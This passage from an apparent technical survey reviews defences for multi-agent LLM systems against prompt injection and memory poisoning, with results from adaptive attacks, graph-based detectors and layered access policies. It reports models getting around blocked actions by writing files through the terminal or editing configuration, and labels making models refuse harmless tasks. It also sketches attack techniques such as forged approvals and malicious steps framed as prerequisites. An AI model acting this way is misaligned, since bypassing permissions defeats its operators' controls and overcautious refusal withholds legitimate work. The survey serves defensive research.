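The number of sources behind each memory explains the gap. If a memory depends on four turns, it has a 0.99⁴, or about 96%, chance of surviving a random deletion of 1% of turns. A loss of 73% would correspond to roughly 130 sources per memory. With short summaries, deletion removes a much smaller share of memories, and in this test answers were also better before any deletion.

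Every derivation record involves the same choice between recording too many parents, which causes good memories to be deleted along with the bad, and recording too few, which leaves some poisoned memories in place. Lin and colleagues report that, in agents that learn new skills from old ones, removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it, even though the researchers assumed perfect knowledge of which skills came from which.

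An operator can also restore the whole memory to an earlier state. This does not require a derivation record, but it discards everything useful that the agent has learned since. It can also bring back data that someone has deleted in the meantime. Lin and colleagues therefore require that a rollback at time *t* to an earlier time *t*₀ satisfy

restored memory = P*ₜ*(memory at *t*₀),

where P*ₜ* removes whatever current deletions and access rules forbid. ChronoMem, which restores snapshots in this way, does not cover arbitrary effects outside the memory. A more selective method, dependency-guided rollback repair, traces which actions relied on a faulty memory and repeats only the affected steps. It improved immediate recovery and reduced the cost, but some faults came back.

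It is hard to verify that a deletion has worked. An ordinary search may no longer find a secret that someone could still piece together from related entries, so the MemCut benchmark tests both search and reconstruction. AfterDeleteBench compares an agent that saw and deleted some information with one that never saw it, to separate what the first agent retained from what it could have produced without seeing the information.

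MemSecBench comes closest to following a poisoned entry through its full life cycle. It confirms that the entry is in memory, then tests the harm it causes and the repair. But both tests start from the same freshly poisoned memory, so the repair test doesn't cover the consequences of actions the agent has already taken.

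## Tests of defences that read the text

Linguistic-layer defences try to determine from the text of a memory entry whether it is true and whether acting on it would cause harm, which signatures and labels cannot show. A newer group of defences reads the messages between agents and then changes how the agents are connected, for example by cutting a suspicious agent's links to the rest of the team.

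### Marking text and training the model

Spotlighting helps a model tell outside text from its instructions. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting agents while they run, lists three versions. Delimiting puts markers around the outside text. Datamarking repeats a marker throughout the text, so an attacker cannot escape the block by faking its end. Encoding converts the text into a form such as base64, which a capable model can read but is less likely to mistake for an instruction. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

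*Prompt Infection* (2024) applies the same idea to messages between agents. Its method, LLM Tagging, labels each agent's reply as coming from another agent rather than the user. No defence in the study, including tagging, was particularly effective alone. Tagging combined with marking stopped every attack tested, and tagging combined with a written reminder to the model let 3% of attacks through.

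In the supplier system, a tag would identify the Researcher as the author of the summary, so the Validator would be less likely to mistake the summary for the employee's request. But the tag would not show that the claim about the compliance department came from a website, and the model could still ignore the tag.

Training is meant to make the model more resistant to injected instructions. StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts instructions and data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to follow only instructions in the first part. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer an answer that follows the user's instruction over one that follows an injected instruction. An instruction hierarchy ranks sources, typically with the developer above the user and the user above tool output, and trains the model to obey the higher source when they conflict.

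Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that such training can offer only statistical protection. A model that refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time leaves the attacker the remaining 1%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Agents also need to follow some instructions they find in data, such as those in a tool's documentation, so a model trained to ignore them all would be safer but less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish legitimate instructions from attacks by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

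### Detectors and reviewers

A detector is a separate program, often a small trained model, that classifies text as harmless or malicious. Other systems give this job to additional agents. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested teams of reviewing agents in 400 attempts using 55 different attacks. Attacks succeeded 30% of the time on ChatGLM and 20% on Llama 2 without the reviewers, and none succeeded with them.

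Even without reviewers, these two old models resisted most of the attacks, so the reviewers had to stop only the remaining 20% to 30%. The perfect score shows that the reviewers could handle these 55 attacks, which were fixed in advance, but an attacker who knew about the reviewers would write different ones.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to them. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful answers from a model. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

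In the automated attacks, a program proposed malicious texts, tested them on the defended model, and used the results to improve the next attempts. Depending on the defence, the program modified earlier texts, trained a language model to write better ones, or used the target model's internals to calculate useful changes. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. The human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

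On AgentDojo's standard attacks, success rates against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching were as low as 1%. An adaptive search raised them above 95% for both defences, and people in the competition found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. One effective technique presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the agent treats the action as part of that request. The fake error reports that Triedman and colleagues used to hijack orchestrators work in much the same way.

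StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign, were also among the 12 defences. Both train models on examples of attacks, with the aim of making them resist new ones too. Nasr and colleagues conclude that none of the 12 is robust to strong adaptive attacks. besthub.dev's *Why Most LLM Defense Strategies Fail Against Adaptive Attacks*, a secondary summary of the research, gives attack success rates above 90% against three detectors and 71% against a fourth, PIGuard.

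Other researchers have found the same pattern with different methods. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed eight defences, with attack success rates consistently above 50%. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, found their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks to exploit them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%. One of the three was DRIFT, which checks an agent's departures from its plan, so the problem extends beyond simple text filters.

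The logic behind these results is straightforward. If ASR(*a*) is the success rate of attack *a*, the rate that matters against a determined attacker is the highest one over all attacks that the attacker could find:

worst-case rate = max over *a* of ASR(*a*) ≥ ASR(any attack already tested).

The success rate of fixed attacks is therefore only a lower limit on the risk, and a high rate is more informative than a low one because it proves that a working attack exists.

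The adaptive rates do not predict how often attacks will succeed in practice either. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model. Someone who plants text on a website may never learn whether a company's agent read it, but could practise on a copy of the system. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken after a day on rented hardware should not count as secure. They also warn against using these figures to rank defences, because the tests used different benchmarks.

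Fixed attacks are even less informative for current models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which ignored AgentDojo's injected text when it had no defence in place. The percentages in *The Attacker Moves Second* come from older models. A newer model may be harder to attack, but researchers would have to search for new attacks on it to find out.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) concludes from the success of adaptive attacks that defences have to operate at a layer that prompts cannot reach. This conclusion is sound for harms that a fixed rule can describe, such as a payment to an unapproved account, but it does not help when the harm depends on what a message means.

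### Scoring agents and cutting their links

A detector that reads one message at a time cannot compare an agent's statements with those of its neighbours. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns each round of a conversation into a graph. Each node holds an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what an agent has written, and each edge represents the messages sent along one link. A graph neural network combines each agent's data with that of its neighbours and estimates how likely the agent is to be compromised. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of suspicious agents so that the others stop receiving their messages.

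In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents connected in a chain answered common-sense questions while some of them spread wrong answers. Without a defence, the attack success rate rose from 29.06% in the initial round to 45.93% in the third. With G-Safeguard, which cuts links between agents, the rate in the third round was 27.50%. The defence prevented the attack from spreading but removed little of its initial effect.

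G-Safeguard's network learns from labelled examples of attacks, which few companies have, and may not recognise a new kind of attack. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a detector on harmless conversations only. For each agent, it combines three embeddings: the agent's own reply, its neighbours' replies and the average for the whole team. During training, the software adds random noise to some replies and teaches the network to separate them from the normal ones. It then gives each agent *i* the score

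*s*(*i*) = −(average similarity between agent *i* and all agents in the team).

Suppose three agents have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to a fourth. Each agent's similarity to itself is 1. The first three then score −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/4 = −0.775, and the fourth scores −(1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4 = −0.475. The fourth has the highest score, so BlindGuard flags it first and cuts its links.

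In a star, where one central agent is connected to all the others, BlindGuard lowered the success rate of prompt injection from 50.33% to 22.00%. G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled examples, lowered it to 19.33%. BlindGuard did better against an attack on memory when G-Safeguard had learned only from prompt injections. In a chain, that attack succeeded in 19.00% of cases with G-Safeguard and 9.00% with BlindGuard.

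BlindGuard had an advantage in these tests because it always flagged the three agents with the highest scores, and exactly three were compromised. An operator would not know the number of attackers. When Miao and colleagues used a fixed threshold instead, the success rate in the star topology was 27.00%.

In a conversation without an attack, flagging three agents cuts off three harmless ones. Miao and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points. But all the agents were answering the same question, and a majority vote can still give the right answer without a few of them. The supplier system has only one Researcher and one Executor, so cutting off either would stop the work.

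### A false alarm at the centre of a star

Miao and colleagues describe one such mistake, in which an agent at the edge of a star network sent a wrong answer to the centre and BlindGuard flagged the harmless central agent. Cutting the centre's outgoing links happened to stop the attack, because the outer agents could reach each other only through it. In a network with random links, the wrong answer could still have spread by other paths.

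The error was harmless here because the outer agents could answer the question without the centre. If the Supervisor were the centre of the supplier system, the same error would prevent it from assigning any work. An attacker who wanted to shut the system down could try to cause this error.

BlindGuard's other errors follow from its method, which measures how unusual a reply is. In a question about the chance that a student would have to hand in homework, it missed some malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible doubts. It also flagged some harmless agents that used an unusual format or made extra assumptions. BlindGuard would probably miss the false claim about the compliance department too, since the claim concerns supplier records and sounds like ordinary business.

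Miao and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade BlindGuard, in which compromised agents defended a wrong answer by imitating the reasoning behind the correct one. It succeeded in 20.67% of cases in the star topology, slightly less often than the ordinary attack. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one strategy, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* used searches that kept improving the attacks until they worked.

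### Simulating a message before delivery

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard wait until an agent has produced an output. By then, it may already have sent private data through a tool. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, check messages before the agents act on them:

1. The software represents each agent's role, memory, tools and history as numbers, then adds the new message to the recipient's numbers.
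2. A small graph network passes this information along the team's links. Each of its layers approximates one round of conversation, without running the agents' language models.
3. A second network, trained on harmless conversations, tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the whole team. It reconstructs unusual states poorly.
4. If an error exceeds the threshold, the software blocks a message from outside. If someone has altered a message between two agents, it asks the sender to write the message again.

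To set the threshold, Shi and colleagues measure reconstruction errors in harmless conversations. If *m* is the median error and MAD is the median distance from *m*, the threshold is

τ = *m* + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD.

For example, if the median is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, the software would flag any error above about 0.19. Using medians keeps a few extreme conversations from distorting the threshold.

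Across four kinds of attack and four topologies, SAIGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 34.62% to 5.37% and raised task accuracy from 63.78% to 89.83%. In the same tests, the success rate was 17.36% with G-Safeguard and 20.29% with BlindGuard.

Part of this advantage comes from how SAIGuard responds when an attack targets an agent directly. It replaced the malicious prompt it detected with a harmless one, so the agent could go back to work, while the other two defences could only cut the agent off. This remedy is available to a company within its own system, but often not for an agent run by an outside supplier.

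The simulation may also matter less than the name suggests. On a set of poisoned documents, SAIGuard's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 98.68% with the simulation and 95.95% without it. Most of the detection on this dataset therefore seems to come from recognising unusual content, not from predicting how it would spread.

The attacks in these tests came from existing datasets, so the 5.37% is open to the same doubt as other scores from fixed attacks. SAIGuard reads only text, so it could miss an instruction hidden in an image.

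### Comparing memories with each other

Poisoned memories can look normal, so A-MemGuard compares the conclusions that different memories lead to. According to Lin and colleagues, it retrieves several related memories, reasons from them along independent paths, and treats disagreement as a sign of possible poisoning. It stores what it learns from a detected attack as a "lesson" for later tasks.

Suppose an agent has to pay Northgate. Three memories of past payments lead it to pay account 4410, while a recent note leads it to pay account 7731. The note contains no command and nothing unusual, so a detector might let it through. Comparing the payments that each memory or note leads to exposes the recent note, because its payment goes to a different account.

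However, the comparison does not show which account is correct. If Northgate really has changed banks, the new number disagrees with the old ones in the same way. An attacker who plants four notes with the false number can also make the genuine memories look like the exception. Louck describes this as manufactured corroboration, and a comparison of conclusions is more vulnerable to it than a record of origins. The comparison is also impossible when there is only one memory about a supplier.

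RobustRAG, another system in the survey, applies a similar principle to retrieved documents. It processes passages separately before combining the results, and it can certify a minimum answer quality if no more than a set number of passages are corrupted.

### False claims and permitted harm

Despite these weaknesses, defences that read text can address two problems that permissions and labels cannot. The first is a false claim from a trusted source. Suppose the employee asks the agents to delete suppliers that have gone out of business, and the company trusts an industry register to identify them. If the register wrongly lists Northgate as closed, the label is correct and the Executor has permission to delete the record. A model that reads the record might detect that Northgate sent an invoice yesterday and prompt the employee to check.

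The second is a harmful request within the sender's permissions. An attacker who takes over the Supervisor could use it to tell the Executor to change every supplier's address to the same one. Each change is permitted, and the Executor normally takes instructions from the Supervisor. A rule could stop this only if someone had anticipated it, but a model could flag the changes because hundreds of unrelated companies are unlikely to share an address.

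In both examples, the model needs something to compare the claim with. A new supplier has no history to check against, and a detector has little to recognise in a plausible lie. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which plain false statements got past the content filters. Giving less weight to untrusted sources could restore accuracy, but it could also exclude true information from them.

Attackers can fool these defences, and the harm that results depends on what a favourable verdict allows. If a reviewer can only object, fooling it does not weaken the permission check. For example, the Observer in Safin and colleagues' pipeline can remove claims but cannot authorise actions. But if a reviewer's approval can unlock a payment or raise a label, an attacker can do either just by fooling the reviewer.

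## Experiments that combine access rules with text-level defences

A message filter and a rule that limits actions can each stop some attacks that the other misses. They can also miss the same attacks, or block more legitimate work together than either would alone. Safin and colleagues tested such a combination in their four-agent pipeline. An Observer edits the Researcher's summary, the Validator judges the task, and code at the Executor verifies a signed token and checks a policy before anything reaches the database.

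### Forged approvals in a four-agent pipeline

The database held the headers of 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron and ran in a sandbox where the Executor's changes took real effect. Safin and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran the main tests with three random seeds. A 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 filled every role that needed a language model.

In the memory poisoning attack, a compromised routine replaced the Validator and forged an approval for every task. In the hijacking attack, the Validator worked normally, but the Researcher retrieved a document containing the claim that another agent had already approved the task.

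| Attack and defence | Unsafe tasks carried out | Unsafe tasks that passed or bypassed review | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning, no authorization checks | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning, token and policy checks | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hijacking, no authorization checks | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Hijacking, token and policy checks | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Hijacking, token and policy checks plus Observer | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

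Under memory poisoning, the authorization checks limited the damage, but the Validator still approved everything. Under hijacking, the Validator treated the ready-made approval as suspicious and refused all the unsafe tasks, but it also refused about half of the safe ones. The token and policy checks could not reverse these refusals, because they can only block actions that the Validator has approved. The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% therefore reflects variation in the Validator's answers.

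The Observer did help by cutting the forged approval out of the summary, which let the Validator judge the task on its merits. The number of safe tasks blocked fell from 53 of 108 to eight. However, the Validator also approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks, up from none. Safin and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous forgery had made it reject tasks indiscriminately, and that without the forgery it made ordinary errors of judgement. The policy check blocked all three unsafe tasks, so the two layers complemented each other in this test.

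Safin and colleagues also tested the token check and the policy check separately, against an attacker who held the key for signing tokens. The token check alone let every unsafe action through, the same result as with no check, while the policy check alone blocked them all. An attacker with the key can sign anything, so a valid signature shows who vouched for an action but not whether the system should permit it. The test used a single seed and did not include attackers without the key, against whom tokens should prevent forgery and reuse.

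### Results that follow from the design

Most of the memory poisoning results were certain in advance. The compromised routine approves every task, so the review always fails, and without a later check every unsafe action reaches the database. The 0% result with authorization was equally certain, because the main policy was copied from the safe and unsafe labels that Safin and colleagues used to grade the results. This result shows that the code enforces the policy it receives.

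To make the test less circular, they wrote a second policy by hand, listing the resources each type of action may touch without using the labels. Its decisions matched the labels on all 60 tasks, and it again let no unsafe action through. But the same group wrote both the tasks and the policy. Even if the 24 unsafe tasks were a random sample of those a company might face, a policy that blocks all 24 could still miss up to about 14% of unsafe tasks (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Running more seeds would not narrow this interval, because a fixed policy gives the same answer every time.

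The Observer's results depended on a model's behaviour, so they could have turned out differently. Without the Observer, the 95% interval for blocked safe tasks runs from 28% to 70%, and its lower end is far above 7.4%. The improvement is therefore credible for this model and this attack, but the attack was unusually easy to detect. In a separate test on 120 matched cases, half clean and half hijacked, the Observer gave every clean case an injection score of 0 and every hijacked case a score of 1. A subtler document might get past both the Observer and the Validator, leaving the policy as the only defence.

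### Signatures, sanitisers and privileges in a six-agent system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers a wider range of attacks. Its test system had six agents: an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 malicious texts each, for a total of 700 attempts. When instructions in the system prompt were the only protection, attacks could still make four of the six agents exceed their role in at least one way.

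| Defence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages that carry their provenance | 91% fewer successful injections between agents |
| Sanitising text at every boundary between agents | 78% fewer successful injections through tool output |
| Only the tools each role needs | no successful privilege escalation |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | 84% of attacks that spread through the orchestrator caught |

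Together, the defences reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% (about 218 successful attempts) to 4.2% (29). *Beyond Single-Model Injection* attributes the remaining successes to direct injections that the sanitiser's classifier did not recognise and to instructions hidden in formats that its structural check did not flag. The sanitiser, a defence that reads text, was thus the weakest point. Without defences, 43% of injections through tool output succeeded. A 78% reduction would leave about 19 successes among the 200 attempts of this kind, roughly two-thirds of the 29 that remained overall.

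Signing seems to have worked much better here than in the four-agent pipeline, where it had no effect, but in that test Safin and colleagues had given the attacker the key. The 91% is also for signatures and provenance combined, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The four defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow with 15 messages. The sanitiser added 180 milliseconds, or 12 per handoff, and the signatures added the other 45. The anomaly detector runs in parallel with the agents, so it adds no delay. However, the slides for *Beyond Single-Model Injection* describe it as flagging deviations before they reach the orchestrator. To guarantee that, the system would have to hold each message until the detector had finished. Otherwise, some of the 84% may be attacks that it detects only after delivery.

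### Trust labels, permissions and memory

Two papers from October 2026 examine agents that work under permissions and also read warnings about a message's origin, which are a linguistic-layer defence. In the attack, a remote agent with valid login credentials asks the target to install a program under the pretext of routine maintenance. Once the program runs, the attacker can use it to steal a file without going through the target's model again.

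*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* separates four outcomes that a single attack success rate would merge. In 900 runs across three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) and five Chinese models, the model refused in 50.1% of cases, stopped partway in 13.8%, and complied but was blocked by the program's permissions in 9.1%. The attacker obtained the file in the remaining 27.0%. With OpenClaw and Kimi K2.7 Code, the model complied every time with a disguised request to repair a script, but permissions prevented every theft. The attack success rate of 0% would not show that the model had complied.

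Permissions often failed because they covered only one way of performing an action. After Hermes blocked the model from writing to a protected location, the model wrote the file through the terminal. After OpenClaw blocked a command, the model edited the configuration file directly. A rule against an action has to cover every tool that can produce the same effect.

In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) tested two warning labels in a follow-up experiment. The weak label said only that a message had come from another agent. The strong one also told the model to treat the message as untrusted, and the system prompt repeated this instruction. In some runs, the attacker added a forged header claiming that the message came directly from the user. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model complied at least partly, with 100 runs per cell.

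| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label, forged header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | not tested | 72% | 34% | 52% |

The strong label helped considerably against the ordinary attack, but one forged line undid most of the benefit on Claude Code. OpenClaw showed no such loss. Han attributes the difference to how each program assembles the model's context, but the programs also differ in permissions and memory, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

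Han's results also suggest that labels and permissions influence each other. On Claude Code without a label, the models complied in 74 runs, and the attacker got the file in 68 of them (92%). With the strong label, they complied in 13 runs, and the attacker got the file in two (15%). If the label affected only a model's first decision, the attacker should have got the file in about 12 of those 13 runs. Perhaps a model that has read the warning is less likely to look for another route when a permission blocks it. But the label also changed which of the five models complied, and 13 runs are too few to be conclusive.

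Results from a harmless task give some support to this explanation. Han had a remote agent ask Claude Code to register a read-only calculator, which requires a change to a protected configuration file. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strong label cut the completion rate from 95% to 15%, because the model stopped at the file permission in 17 of 20 runs. GLM-5.3 went from completing every run to refusing every run. MiniMax-M3 still completed all 20, in several cases by using the command line to get around the permission. The interaction that may have stopped thefts therefore also stopped legitimate work. On OpenClaw, the label did not lower the completion rate.

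An agent's memory of an earlier task could override the label's effect. Han gave agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro a record of an earlier task of the same type. Across four combinations of program, label and attack, the model complied in 40% of runs without such a record, 81% with a record of success and 6% with a record of failure. On Claude Code with the strong label, a record of success raised compliance from 10% to 80%. The memory carried no warning. In a 20-run test in the earlier paper, labelling a similar memory as unverified restored the refusal rate to 100%. An attack that has succeeded once may therefore be easier to repeat if a company labels messages from other agents but not memories.

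A rule barring remote agents from having new tools installed would not depend on what the model remembered, but neither paper set permission levels for remote agents. The size of the label effects is also uncertain. With the same attack and no label, the theft rate on OpenClaw rose from 35% in the first paper to 73% in the second, and Han could not establish why. In a comparison Han ran on a single day, compliance was 10 to 17 percentage points lower with the weak label than with no label, a difference that could be due to chance. That comparison did not include the strong label, and no attacker adapted to the defences.

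### Stopping an attack without seeing it

Han's results suggest that a defence at one point can change what happens at another. That seems to conflict with Chu's theorem of "defence non-transferability", according to which a control at one layer is powerless against an attack at another. Chu's seven layers are the foundation model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of installed components, and governance. Each layer *i* has its own kind of data, R*ᵢ*, and no two kinds overlap. Suppose a defence *d* reads only R*ᵢ*, and an attack *a* places its malicious content only in R*ⱼ*. The proof sketch then argues that *d* receives the same input with or without the attack, so that

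Pr(*d* responds | *a*) = Pr(*d* responds | no attack).

The four-agent study can test this. Its policy check operates at the tool layer and reads only the proposed action and the resources it touches, while the forged approval belongs to coordination between agents. For any given unsafe task, the check receives the same input whether the approval is genuine or forged, so it cannot detect the forgery, but it still blocks the action. Chu's formal claim covers blocking as well as detection, and compares the rate with the defence to the rate without it. In this experiment, the policy check raised the blocking rate from 0% to 100%, so the claim fails as written. The proof sketch supports only the narrower equation above, which holds here because the policy would refuse the action in either case.

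The argument also overlooks that one kind of data can influence another even when the two are entirely separate. In the supplier example, the false claim enters as text on a web page and later changes a tool call from an address correction to a deletion. A check on tool calls doesn't read the page, but it can inspect the changed call. Chu acknowledges that the most dangerous attacks often cross several layers, and each crossing gives a defence something new to inspect.

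The theorem holds if we assume that the attack changes nothing in the defence's input. It then nearly restates that assumption, but it is still a useful warning. A filter on web pages cannot detect a malicious program inside an installed tool. A policy that allows payments to any registered supplier cannot distinguish a fraudulent payment to one of them from a genuine one. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* describes the same limit in system-level policies, which cannot use context to distinguish authorised from unauthorised uses of a capability within one privilege level.

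Chu concludes that every layer needs its own defence. The four-agent results support the less demanding rule of placing a check wherever harm can leave the system. A check on database changes covers attacks that arrive through web pages, messages or memory, as long as its rules forbid the harmful change.

### How many attacks pass both layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual argument for layered defences. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *mᵢ* and the layers fail independently, an attack gets past all of them with probability *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *mₙ*.

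Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts against the supplier system and a filter stops 900. The policy permits a fifth of the harmful actions they might attempt, such as changing a genuine address to a false one. If the wording of an attack is unrelated to the action it requests, 20 of the remaining 100 attempts succeed. But attackers who know the policy will attempt only permitted actions, so all 100 attempts that pass the filter succeed.

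The attacker can also adapt the wording. The results below are for the case where this raises the filter's miss rate from 10% to 90%, as adaptive attacks have done to many filters.

| Successful attempts out of 1,000 | Attacker chooses actions without regard to the policy | Attacker chooses only permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Filter misses 10% | 20 | 100 |
| Filter misses 90% | 180 | 900 |

In the middle column, the policy limits successes to 200 however badly the filter performs, while in the right-hand column the number of successes depends entirely on the filter. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why multiplying two measured miss rates can give a far too optimistic estimate when the attackers in the measurements weren't tailoring their attacks to both defences.

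The policy also has a benefit that the count doesn't measure. Suppose a false address does 1 unit of damage and a deletion does 10. Without a policy, the 100 attempts that pass the filter could all be deletions and cause 1,000 units of damage. If a policy forbids deletions, 100 successful false-address attacks cause 100 units. Against an attacker who knows the rules, a narrower policy mainly reduces the harm per success, so a company should first remove the most damaging actions from the permitted set.

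Layers can fail together even when nobody plans it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recalls a result by Eckhardt and Lee on independently written programs: differences in the difficulty of cases are enough to make their failures coincide. Suppose two filters each miss 2% of easy attacks and 18% of hard ones, and half of the 1,000 attacks are hard. Each filter misses 10% overall, so multiplication predicts ten joint misses. The actual expectation is

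500 × 0.02² + 500 × 0.18² = 16.4.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* also describes an earlier measurement of seven defences against jailbreaks. Failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that could be compared, with coefficients between 0.30 and 0.75, where 0 means no association and 1 means that two defences always fail together. More attacks passed the whole stack than multiplying the defences' separate failure rates would predict. Almost every association disappeared once the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, much as Eckhardt and Lee's result would suggest. Every defence in that test depended on the same model, and none checked provenance or permissions, so the coefficients may not apply to a text filter combined with an access policy.

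Removing one defence at a time is a more direct way to test a combination of defences. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) did this for AuthGraph, which combines a fixed block on certain tools, a language model that checks the choice of tool, and a check on where each argument came from. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 40% of attacks succeeded without any defence and 1% with all three parts. The rate was 12% without the fixed block, 21% without the model's check and 18% without the argument check, so each part stopped attacks that the other two let through.

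The three increases add up to 48 percentage points, but the complete defence removes only 39. If the parts were filters that only discarded attacks, each increase would count the attacks that only one part stops, so no attack would be counted twice and the total could not exceed 39. Removing a part must therefore have changed how the agent or the other checks behaved, unless the rates vary a lot between runs. Either way, the increases cannot be treated as separate scores to add or multiply.

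### Which layer decides and which advises

Suppose P(*a*) is 1 if the policy permits action *a* and 0 otherwise, and R(*a*) is 1 if a model that reviews the action raises no objection. A system can combine them in two ways:

allow(*a*) = P(*a*) × R(*a*), or allow(*a*) = max(P(*a*), R(*a*)).

Under the first rule, the reviewer can only object, so an attacker who fools it must still get an action past the policy. Fooling the reviewer is enough to get the action through under the second rule. Actions with serious consequences should therefore use the first rule.

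Under the first rule, wrong refusals accumulate. If the policy wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate actions and the reviewer independently blocks 7%, only about 88% (0.95 × 0.93) go through. The Observer avoids this problem because it edits text and blocks nothing.

*ToolFence* (2026) relaxes the strict rule. Code approves calls that fit a plan made in advance, and a language model reviews the rest and can approve steps the plan left out. With Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on tool-using agents, 5.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.0% when a model judged every action. The combined system also completed slightly more tasks under attack (44.3% versus 42.0%) and needed only about a third as many decisions from the model. The differences in attack success and task completion are small, but they suggest that code can handle the clear cases without reducing security.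 The model's ability to approve extra steps remains a risk, and a company could limit it to actions that are easy to reverse.

*LivePI* (2026) uses a text detector's findings as one input to a fixed access policy. The detector checks text for suspicious instructions before the model reads it. Before each tool call, the policy takes into account the detector's findings, the tool, its arguments and whether the session has already handled untrusted content. In Safin and colleagues' pipeline, passing the detector's findings to the policy in this way would have preserved the warning that the Observer deleted. The policy could then have required human approval for any task whose summary had contained a forged claim. The policy should never relax its rules because the detector found nothing.

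For the supplier system, these results suggest the following order:

1. When a web page arrives, code records its origin, before any model can rewrite the text.
2. The Observer removes forged approvals from the Researcher's summary and reports what it found to the policy, but cannot raise the summary's trust label.
3. The Validator and the Executor work from the edited summary, and the Executor proposes an exact database call.
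4. The policy refuses forbidden calls outright. It also takes into account where the arguments came from and what the Observer reported.
5. A reviewing model examines permitted calls whose effects are serious or hard to reverse. It can stop a call or refer it to the employee.
6. Just before execution, code confirms that the call is identical to the one that passed these checks. A single-use token tied to the exact arguments can do this, as long as no agent holds the signing key.

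If the policy and the reviewer can only refuse calls, swapping steps 4 and 5 would not change which calls go through. Putting the policy first saves model calls and keeps forbidden requests away from a reviewer that an attacker might fool. If step 6 were moved, however, an agent could get approval for one address and submit another.

A refusal should also apply to later attempts to achieve the same effect. If the policy blocks a deletion and the Executor then tries to overwrite the record with blanks, the policy should check the overwrite as strictly as the deletion. A rule that covers only the delete command would miss the overwrite, and Han's runs show that models do look for such workarounds.

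Operators should test the whole chain with ordinary tasks as well as attacks, because defences can break each other. When *The Price of Safety* (2026) wrapped four memory defences around one store, the component that ranks search results lost access to the store and failed on every question. The fault was easy to find because the program crashed, and it was fixed before the reported runs. The paper points out that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. A memory that returns nothing also returns no poisoned entries, so a test that counted only successful attacks would have given it a perfect score.

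## Evidence from deployed systems

Evidence about deployed systems comes from security researchers who demonstrate attacks, companies that report what they see in ordinary use, and vendors that document the controls they ship. A demonstration proves that a weakness exists, but it does not show how often an attacker could exploit it. Company reports show what people attempt but often omit how many attempts succeeded. Whether a control has prevented any harm is also unclear from vendor documentation, which describes only how the control should work.

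### Four weaknesses in OpenClaw

Many agents can start other agents, called subagents, to handle part of a task. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined what a subagent receives from its parent in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. They assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent, for example through prompt injection, and asked how far the damage could spread. They kept most of OpenClaw's default settings but switched on command-line access.

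A secure system, they argue, should follow three rules. If agent *a* starts agent *b*, then *b* should have only the memory that *a* selects for it and only the resources that its role requires:

memory(*b*) ⊆ selected(*a*, *b*) and access(*b*) ⊆ required(role of *b*).

Under the third rule, only an agent's direct parent or the main agent may terminate it. OpenClaw broke all three rules, and a fourth demonstration exposed a problem with outdated information.

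| Weakness | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
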